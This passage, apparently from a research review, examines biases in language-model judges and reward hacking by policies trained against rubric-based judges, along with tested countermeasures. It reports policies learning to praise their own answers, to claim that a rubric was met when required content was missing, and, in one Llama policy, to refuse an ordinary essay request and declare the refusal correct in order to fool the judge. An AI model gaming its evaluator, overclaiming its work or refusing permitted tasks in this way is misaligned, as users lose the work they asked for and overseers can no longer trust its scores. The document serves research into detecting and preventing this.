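### The judge's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models recognize and favor their own text. This is harder to test than the other effects because two models rarely write the same answer, so a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better. In *MM-JudgeBias*, judges tended to give their own responses higher scores, but those responses may have been better. On Soumik's 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

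A cleaner test keeps the text and changes only the name attached to it. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) told a small Qwen judge that one of the answers came from "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or a "Human Expert". About 91% of its verdicts stayed the same. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier verdicts, which they described either as its own or as another model's. The description changed its accuracy after the review by at most 0.8 percentage points.

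Names alone therefore seem to have little effect, but a judge could still favor a familiar style. It is also unclear whether judges' preference for their own text has shrunk. Soumik cites a 2026 study that found no strong link between this preference and a judge's ability, so better judges may be no less prone to it. The preference can distort scores on every axis, and it matters most when the judge is related to one of the models it compares.

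### Confident wording

EMBER, a 2024 benchmark, found that judges tended to mark down answers that expressed doubt. In Yin and colleagues' newer test, wrong answers began with phrases like "It is definitively established that" and right ones with "It is possible that". Claude still picked the right answer 99% of the time, and the other two judges more than 92%. For questions the judge can answer correctly itself, confident wording is now a minor problem.

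*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) tested how language models score hedged answers to interview questions. When a candidate answered a question about handling feedback with "I try to take it constructively", Llama 3.1 8B gave the answer a 1 for lack of detail. Llama 3.3 70B gave a 2 to a similar answer about resolving conflicts. The researchers attribute the low scores to tentative phrasing, but these answers are also short on detail, so confident versions might score nearly as low.

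For most arguments, the judge can't look up whether the conclusion is correct. If it treats confidence as a sign of quality, it will reward overclaiming, for example by preferring a bold answer about bus lanes to a measured one.

An experiment on overclaiming needs a different standard from Yin and colleagues'. A judge scoring overclaiming should lower the score for a word like "plainly", which a judge choosing the true answer should ignore. The experiment therefore has to measure whether the score moves in the right direction, which none of these studies did.

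The same kind of experiment could help explain Henselmans and colleagues' finding that defenses with more words like "might" and "perhaps" got lower scores for grounds. Removing those words and scoring the defense again would show whether the judges were reacting to the wording or to a weak argument.

### Invented references

In Yin and colleagues' tests, invented references misled all three judges more than anything else in the table. The researchers added made-up studies, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. Gemma's accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

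Ignorance can't explain most of these errors. The questions in this test and in the one on confident wording both came from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that people often answer wrongly. Claude got 99% right in the wording test and 79% in the reference test, so the references probably lowered its score by about 20 points. Some of that drop may be due to the jargon, which the researchers added at the same time.

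A citation doesn't always make a model more likely to accept a claim. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real, invented or no citations, and counted how often the models responded with false information. On false claims, an invented citation lowered the error rate by 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, as if the citation had counted against the claim. It raised the error rate by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

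Invented citations raised every model's error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 points. The prestige of the journal made almost no difference. These models were responding to claims, not scoring arguments, but a judge could also accept a false claim because a study appears to support it, or reject a true claim because the study looks invented.

Both mistakes confuse citation accuracy with the truth of the claim. The bus lane on Mill Road did cut journey times, so a passage that cites an invented study as evidence should get a lower citation score, but the fake citation shouldn't make the judge doubt that journey times fell.

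### Claims of quality and polished non-answers

The bus-lane writer could also add, "This fully answers the shopkeepers' concern." A careless judge might then mark the objection as answered, even though the sentence contains no answer. Several studies have tested similar claims about quality, but those claims came from outside the text being judged. Yin and colleagues told judges that most people preferred the wrong answer, and the judges still picked the right one 88% to 95% of the time.

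*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of how these biases arise inside models, tests a cue usually called "refinement", which tells the judge that an answer is an improved version. The cue shifted scores on all nine sets of questions, upward in one condition and downward in the other, so calling a text improved doesn't reliably raise its score.

An evasive answer can score well if it is fluent enough. LLMBar tests whether judges notice when an answer doesn't follow its instructions. It pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially attractive. With a basic prompt, Soumik's five judges picked the better answer in 67% to 84% of 200 such pairs. The two answers in a pair aren't altered copies of one text, so the results can't show which superficial feature misled a judge. Even contentless or templated answers have won high scores on benchmarks that use model judges.

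### People who judge debates

People are susceptible to some of the same features. After their detective-story debates had passed the model judge's quality check, Liu and colleagues showed them to 369 people, who each read one debate and decided which side was accusing the real culprit. In each altered debate, one side used one of four techniques:

- returning repeatedly to a fact from its opening, as a fixed reference point (anchoring)
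- fallacies
- technical or legal jargon
- extra length

The other side's speeches stayed the same. The technique sometimes helped the side that was right and sometimes the side that was wrong, so the researchers could separate its effect from the strength of the case.

Overall, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant, and there was no clear evidence that they differed.

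The longer speeches also included an extra reason and the facts behind it. People who found them more convincing may have been responding to that evidence, so the 11.1 points can't be attributed to length alone.

People chose the side that spoke first about 60% of the time, whether or not that side was right. This could be an order effect like the one in model judges. However, the same side always spoke first in each of the four stories, so the first speaker may have had the stronger case in some of them.

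30% of participants correctly named the side that was using a technique. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have made them less likely to be persuaded, but they named the side after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to see bias in a side they already disbelieve.

Six language models also judged the debates, but their verdicts don't measure how susceptible models are, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one model toward the side using the technique and moved none away. In one of these debates, adding jargon to the wrong side reduced the number of models that judged correctly from five of six to none. Large effects are therefore possible, but the selected debates can't be used to estimate how common they are. The same selection may have made the effect on people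 larger than it would be for ordinary jargon or fallacies.

### Judges that reason first

Jayarao and colleagues tested whether a judge is harder to mislead if it reasons before giving a verdict. They used small Qwen 3 models that can run with or without reasoning. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model gave consistent verdicts after various changes.

| Change | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
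|---|---|---|
| Order of the answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Note that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Irrelevant note, such as that one assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Worse answer made longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Reasoning helped in every case but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times the computation. Some of the inconsistency may be random, because the judges ran, with and without reasoning, at settings that let verdicts vary between runs. Even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was too weak to judge hard chat comparisons. It got 45% right without reasoning and 47% with it, both worse than guessing.

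Soumik prompted larger models to analyze the answers step by step and got more mixed results. On LLMBar, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 74% to 87%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 83.5%. The preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini, so most of the bias remained.

Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning in seven of their 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, to keep the comparison fair. Those two had position biases of 0.083 and 0.094, among the highest in the study. The order effect may be smaller when reasoning is left on.

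### Whether training would find the same weaknesses

A policy won't necessarily learn to exploit a bias that researchers find by altering text, because training can only reinforce what the policy already writes at least occasionally. Suppose a feature appears in a share p of the policy's drafts and adds b points to the score. In a simple model where training changes only how often the feature appears, the initial push toward it is proportional to b × p × (1 − p).

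If invented references add 2 points to a draft's score but appear in only one draft in a thousand, training's initial push toward them is 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. If an extra paragraph adds only 0.1 points but appears in half the drafts, the push toward it is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. Training would at first push the policy toward longer drafts about twelve times as hard as toward invented references, even though the references add twenty times as many points. If the references became more common, the push toward them would grow, and at one draft in ten it would be larger than the push toward length.

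Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, and note that they didn't study whether training would produce them. Training may also produce features that no researcher thought to test, or combinations of features that each have a small effect. Before training begins, a developer can at least count how often the known features appear in the policy's drafts and measure how many points each one adds to the judge's score.

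## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Researchers can alter texts to find out which features can sway a judge, but they have to train a policy against the judge to see which of those features the policy learns to use. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and scientific questions and graded the answers with the reference panel mentioned earlier.

### A weak judge and a strong one

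Each question had its own rubric of weighted yes/no criteria, and the reward was the weighted sum described earlier. The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters. It trained on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions and wrote 16 answers to each one for the judge to score.

The researchers ran the training four times, using each of two judges in both medicine and science and keeping everything else the same. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of the reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, agreed on 92% in both subjects. It costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still use weak judges.

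The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to test questions during training. With the strong judge, the panel's score rose along with the judge's. With the weak judge, the two scores diverged. On medical questions, the weak judge's score kept rising to the end, but the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On science questions, the panel's score rose only from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stopped improving.

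Results were similar with a different grader on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained on the weak judge's scores improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but its table gives about 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

Training against the weak judge helped at first, and the model was better at step 200 than at the start. But a developer who saw only the weak judge's scores would not have known to stop there.

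### The exploitation rate

A rising score can mix real improvement with undeserved credit. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the policy had apparently just learned to satisfy. Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions, and the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that every member of the panel rejects, counted by weight:

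exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three reject doesn't count, so the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds.

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
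| Medical | Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that, according to the panel, the policy hadn't done. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, got higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

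*Rubric Dropout* uses a related measure called the "overclaim fraction", the share of criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects. Despite its name, it measures the training judge's errors, not overclaiming in the text.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 40 new criteria in every 25 steps. If the policy also makes 60 real improvements in that time, the rate is 40%. If it later makes only 20 real improvements, the rate is 67%. The widening gap between the weak judge's score and the panel's is therefore stronger evidence of hacking than the rate alone.

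The panel could also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 pass/fail labels in each subject. The panel's unanimous verdicts and the strong judge both reached a macro-F1 of about 80 out of 100. An expert might side with either when they disagree, so some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may be the panel's mistakes. The weak judge scored only four to six points lower on the same labels, a gap that someone choosing a judge from an agreement table could easily ignore. In training, however, it gave about seven times as many credits that the panel rejected as the strong judge did.

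### Three ways to get undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 such credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's and the panel's explanations and wrote a sentence on what the judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into three types. The examples apply these types to the bus-lane passage.

- **Partly met compound criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things, and the judge passes an answer that has only some of them. "Mentions the shopkeepers' objection and answers it" passes because the writer mentions it.
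- **Implied content taken as stated (34.6%).** The judge fills in something that the text never says. The writer recommends a lane on every main road, and the judge assumes that she has explained why Mill Road is typical.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or anything on the right topic. The criterion asks for the cut in journey times, and the judge passes the rise in passenger satisfaction.

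In most of the compound failures, the answer did only one of two required things. The weak judge often passed such answers, even though its instructions were to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part, with an exception for lists of examples.

The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these are general weaknesses of checking text against a rubric, not quirks of one model. The stable mix also suggests that the policy wrote more of the kind of answer the judge already passed too easily, rather than discovering unusual exploits.

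### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs no judge. It compares how the policy writes without the rubric, as in training, with how it writes when given the rubric.

1. The researchers put the rubric for a question into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers.
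2. For each answer, they record the average log-probability per token, which measures how likely the policy was to write that text. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. They calculate the same figure for the same answer with the rubric removed from the instructions.
4. They subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the results over 300 questions.

If the average log-probability is −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap should move toward zero as the policy learns to write text that meets the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric.

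It did so in all four runs, but under the weak judge it stalled or reversed partway through. The correlation between the gap and the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, a developer who stopped where the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. This benefit is modest, and the gap is mainly useful for showing that the policy has stopped improving.

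The measure works because the policy was already good at following a rubric before training. At that point, the panel gave it 0.75 when it could see the medical criteria. After training with the weak judge, it never scored above 0.38 without the criteria. Much of this shortfall came from not knowing what the criteria were.

This also limits what the gap can detect. A policy can satisfy the rubric increasingly well even if its criteria are wrong.

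### When the judge is right but the rubric isn't

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for that by comparing the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the policy trained against the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

Without the rubrics, the panel scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions:

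| Dimension | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All three models preferred the original when they judged separately. A stronger training judge reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

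The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. The researchers used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these were for particular facts, and the rest were for disclaimers or features of style. Criteria that required the answer to be correct, or to leave something out, carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

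On an average rubric of this kind, a text that meets every presence criterion and fails all the others scores about 0.90, while one that makes no errors but contains none of the listed content scores at most 0.09. Rubric writers can easily create this imbalance by accident, because they can list the facts a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer could be wrong, irrelevant or overconfident.

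The policy improved on the criteria that carried more weight. The share of presence criteria it satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. For the same question, answers that satisfied more presence criteria tended to be longer and to contain more incorrect claims. But their error rate was about the same, so the extra mistakes seem to come mostly from making more claims.

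The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that the policy became more careless about each claim, because the scale counts errors without adjusting for the number of claims. An answer with one or two errors gets a 5, and an answer with three or four gets a 3. An answer with 20 claims and one error would therefore get a 5, while an answer with 60 claims and three errors would get a 3, although their error rates are the same. A patient might still prefer the answer with one error.

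The judges were also not entirely "rubric-free". They didn't see the rubric for each question, but their instructions did name the dimensions, including conciseness. They were also told to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Those preferences are reasonable for medical advice, but they closely match how the two models' answers differed, so a judge with other instructions might have preferred the trained policy more often. No doctors or patients were asked to compare the answers.

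The same policy's overall quality fell less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24. HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on absence criteria, but the policy never trained on them, so the result doesn't show that balanced rubrics prevent the damage. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing this directly by changing the balance of the training rubric and running the training again.

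### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, several biases act at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit them. Wang and colleagues get around this by planting one themselves, in a test environment called CHERRL. They give each answer a clean score from an ordinary judge, and a second judge checks for one irrelevant feature:

training score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if it isn't)

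The clean score runs from 0 to 1, so the bonus is large. The researchers can track both parts separately and see when the policy starts to earn the bonus instead of improving its answers. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

They tested four features: particular words or phrases ("lexical"), a kindly closing phrase ("tone"), praise of the answer itself ("self-praise") and a rigid three-part structure ("format"). They planted each in two tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The policy in all eight runs was Qwen3-4B.

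They define the start of hacking as the step at which the average training score exceeds the average clean score by a set amount and the feature appears in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
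| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | No hacking |
| HealthBench | Format | – | No hacking |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good answers and in bad ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means there is no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers. For example, if 10% of bad answers praise themselves, an odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 5.6% of good answers do.

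Biases toward features that are more common in good answers were easier to find. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including a friendly ending that didn't contribute to its success. Self-praise was initially more common in bad answers, so training toward better answers discouraged it for hundreds of steps.

Within each task, the order of the onsets matches the odds ratios exactly, but there are only three runs per task. The simple model of training in the previous section predicts that how often the policy uses a feature at the start should matter too. Wang and colleagues attribute the two runs without hacking to rarity, since the policy seldom ended an instruction-following answer with a blessing or forced medical advice into a rigid format. They think longer training might have produced hacking there too. Six onsets aren't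 enough to separate the effect of a feature's rarity from the effect of its association with good answers.

Hacking also began sooner when the bonus was larger. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. A judge's small biases may therefore be safe only in short runs.

Once hacking began, most features spread quickly, but format spread slowly. When asked to use the required structure, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the share of answers using that structure took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. A larger model that can produce the format easily might exploit the same bias much faster.

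The policies also ended up worse at their tasks than they would have been with a clean judge. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction-following, the VerInstruct policy scored 33.3 after training on the clean score alone and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. The original model scored 31.7. Yet on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that uses a model judge, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge shares some of the planted preferences.

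### Finding the start from the logs

A developer doesn't have a clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues built a detector that uses only what she would have: the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores at each step. The detector is a language model with tools for searching and analyzing the logs. When it succeeded, it compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, and then narrowed down when the change began.

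It found the hacking in all six runs that had any. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where the change was so gradual that the reference step could be anywhere from 301 to 443. Each run cost about five cents to check. Simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from each of 16 steps in isolation, missed the hacking in three runs. Ending with "Feel free to ask" isn't suspicious in a single answer, but it is when nearly every answer ends that way and none did at the start.

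The evaluation covered only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag a run without it. Each run also had a single bias that left visible traces in the wording or layout. A gradual drift toward bolder conclusions would probably be harder to spot, because it needn't repeat any phrase or layout.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Reasoning made judges harder to mislead in several of the tests with altered text. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also protects judges when a model is trained against them. The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by copying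 the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Judges with and without reasoning were about equally good on ordinary text. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge at an alpha of 0.878, and a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning at 0.859. But training against them led to opposite results. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges of any size eventually got nearly full marks from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge collapsed. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed this. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply.

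The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge achieved this apparent success by learning to refuse ordinary requests and then state that the refusal was correct. Asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, it wrote no essay, claimed that the rules forbade one, and said that it had been right to refuse. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers, and all of them followed much the same pattern. The gold judge accepted such answers, even after several attempts to warn against them in its prompt.

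The strategy also worked on other judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. But another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored about as well as o3 on both parts, and it also relied on text aimed at the judge. The two Qwen policies did less well on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

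Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that hadn't copied the gold judge's reasoning. These agreed with the gold judge almost as well as the judges that had (0.851 for the smaller one), but the policies trained against them scored poorly with the gold judge. The researchers conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential. But the result could also mean that both groups of policies hacked their judges and the gold judge detected it in only one group. A judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, so a trick that works on it is more likely to work on the gold judge too.

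Rubrics didn't solve the problem either. When the gold judge wrote a rubric for each task, the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 0.878 to 0.897, but the policy still got high scores from the smaller judge and low ones from the gold judge. Longer reasoning by the judge used in training did help, as measured by the gold judge. Hacking was worse with judges that reasoned for about 43 tokens than with those that used about 200, and policies did best when trained against judges that used nearly 1,000.

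The gold judge in these experiments, gpt-oss-120b, was also the strong judge for Mahmoud and colleagues. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies didn't learn to fool it on this scale, but the main runs lasted only about 475 steps. Liu and colleagues' policies took longer than that to find their trick, though the steps in the two studies aren't the same size. A strong judge may hold up until a policy happens to write something that fools it.

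### Self-praise that nobody planted

Policies also learn to praise themselves when no researcher has added a bonus for it. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a much larger model than those in the controlled experiments. Training raised its score on their own instruction-following test by 6.7 percentage points. They name reward hacking as one of the main difficulties and added criteria to the rubrics to counter it. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, the model had fooled the judge with stray artifacts and wordy evaluations of its own answers.

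Wang and colleagues cite several training reports together, including *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, also from 2025, as sources on self-praise, flattery, excessive length and similar ways of exploiting a judge.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during rubric training, its baseline model increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric when the derivation or explanation that the user wanted was missing. After 600 steps, a search for phrases that make such claims flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or about 75%. The average rubric score for all the answers was 0.83. A flagged answer isn't necessarily bad, because a model can correctly describe its answer as complete. But the scores were no longer very useful for telling answers apart. For 41.2% of the prompts, all eight of the model's answers got full marks, so the training algorithm couldn't use the rubric to favor any of them.

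Claims of quality had mixed effects in the altered-text tests, but a policy can still learn to use them if they work on the one judge it is trained against. The policy produces many phrasings during training, and those that raise that judge's score become more common.

### What this suggests about arguments

These experiments used medical, scientific and instruction-following tasks, and none of them scored citation accuracy, evasion or overclaiming as separate axes. What follows about arguments is therefore inference. A rubric for the bus-lane passage could easily have the same weaknesses as the medical ones:

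| Axis | What the rubric asks for | What might be enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | "Cites evidence on bus journey times" | Any study of bus lanes, with any figure |
| Evasion | "Acknowledges and answers the shopkeepers' objection" | Acknowledging it |
| Overclaiming | "States the limits of the evidence" | A stock sentence about limits, next to the same bold conclusion |

Citation accuracy seems the most vulnerable to gaming. A judge that can't open the sources can only check whether their topics fit the claims, and loose topical matching was already one of the most common errors in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. Longer essays also contain more claims that need a source. A policy could learn to add citations without getting any feedback on whether they support the text.

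The compound criteria are the obvious danger for evasion. If the judge passes an essay that only mentions an objection, the policy gets no extra reward for answering it. Scoring the mention and the answer separately would help, but the judge might still count a friendly remark about shopkeepers as an answer.

Overclaiming is harder to predict. A rule against going beyond the evidence is an absence criterion, and those had little weight in the medical rubrics. If the rubric instead rewards a statement of limits, the policy will probably learn to include one. The medical policy learned to add safety disclaimers, and the share of disclaimer criteria it satisfied rose from 26% to 60%. But a disclaimer at the end of the bus-lane passage wouldn't make "faster for everyone" any more accurate, and hedges and bold claims could both become more common in the same essay.

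It is also unclear how well these results apply to the largest models. The policies in the controlled experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. A more capable policy may have more real improvements to make before it starts exploiting the judge's mistakes, but it may also find mistakes that a smaller one would not. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so a run with a different random seed could have peaked earlier or later. Other language models determined what counted as hacking, with some checks against human labels.

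InspireDebate is closer to the case of arguments, because it trained a model partly on scores for debates. The model's factual claims became more accurate, though its access to web search may explain part of the improvement. Training on scores for arguments can therefore coincide with better factual accuracy, at least when something in the process checks the facts.

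## Which countermeasures have been tested

When a policy games its judge, a developer can change the rubric, the training procedure or the judge, or keep a separate check that the policy never trains on. Researchers have tested versions of all four, mostly with language models as the attackers, judges and referees.

### Attacking a rubric before training

It is easiest to find flaws in a rubric before training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on 169 tasks that have no honest answer of the kind requested. Each task pairs a small packet of evidence with a request for a conclusion the packet can't support. In one task, the requested answer is a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the packet contains no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of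 trials proved that ivermectin has no effect. An answer with that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

The test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores that answer and a prepared honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against a certificate, which lists what the evidence does and doesn't allow.

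The attack succeeds if its answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks and eleven rubric-writing models, it succeeded 8% of the time against Opus 5's rubrics and 26% against GPT-5.4-mini's, and the other models fell in between. Results by task type are available for three models, whose rubrics were worst at stopping overclaiming. Against those rubrics, the attack succeeded on 52% to 60% of tasks with too little evidence, but never on tasks with a false premise.

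On 45 especially hard tasks, the failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric asking for a decisive, well-cited answer failed on 64% of the tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better than that rubric. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from task-specific criteria exactly which unsupported claim to make.

Telling the rubric-writer to penalize overclaiming helped somewhat. The rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only Sonnet 5's drop was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three models.

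The strongest objection is that these rates depend on which model checks the answers. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the success rate was 33% when Opus 5 checked the answers, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. An attacker told to cheat is also a harsher test than ordinary sampling. In a small trial without such an attacker, a model wrote five answers to each of 18 tasks, and the rubric picked an honest answer in all 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest.

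### Penalizing faults

Qin and colleagues also turned each certificate into a rubric that rewarded honest handling of the evidence and gave zero for any unsupported claim. The attack failed on all 45 hard tasks. This is the best evidence here that a rubric can block overclaiming by penalizing it.

However, the rubric and the standard for checking the answers came from the same certificate, which gave the rubric an unusual advantage. Someone also had to work out beforehand what the evidence allowed, which is the hard part. And 45 tasks can't rule out rare failures. If the true failure rate were 6%, there would still be about a one in 16 chance of seeing none.

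Penalties can also teach a policy to say very little. To test for this, the researchers had three Claude models write rubrics for 48 questions that the evidence did answer. The correct answer outscored both an unnecessary refusal and a confident error in all 144 cases. But the generic rubric also passed, so the test can only detect very bad rubrics. The researchers didn't measure whether the instruction to penalize overclaiming had made refusals more attractive.

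### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses successful attacks to improve the rubric. In each round, an attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if it lowers the flawed answer's score and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision.

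In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, and the repaired one checks the continent too.

The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers by measuring how often the better answer scored higher. Average accuracy was 70.1% with unrepaired rubrics, 77.1% with repaired ones, and 74.0% with the best rival method. When the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy was 71.7%. The repairs hardly lengthened the rubrics, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer checklists.

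Three small policies were then trained with rubrics from several methods, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. Some margins were small. On one benchmark, a 3-billion-parameter policy had a length-controlled win rate of 15.6% before training, 22.8% after training with rubrics from the best competing method, and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones.

But GPT-4.1 judged all these results, and Yang and colleagues call a higher final score only indirect evidence of how much hacking took place. The repairs also cover only the exploits the attacker thought of, and a policy may learn a different one after hundreds of training steps.

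Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat a rubric as a measuring instrument and audit four of its properties:

- **Structure:** whether each criterion is clear and checks one thing
- **Reliability:** whether different judges give similar scores with it
- **Preference fit:** whether it helps a judge predict which answer people prefer
- **Robustness:** how rarely an attacker can get a high score while violating a criterion's purpose

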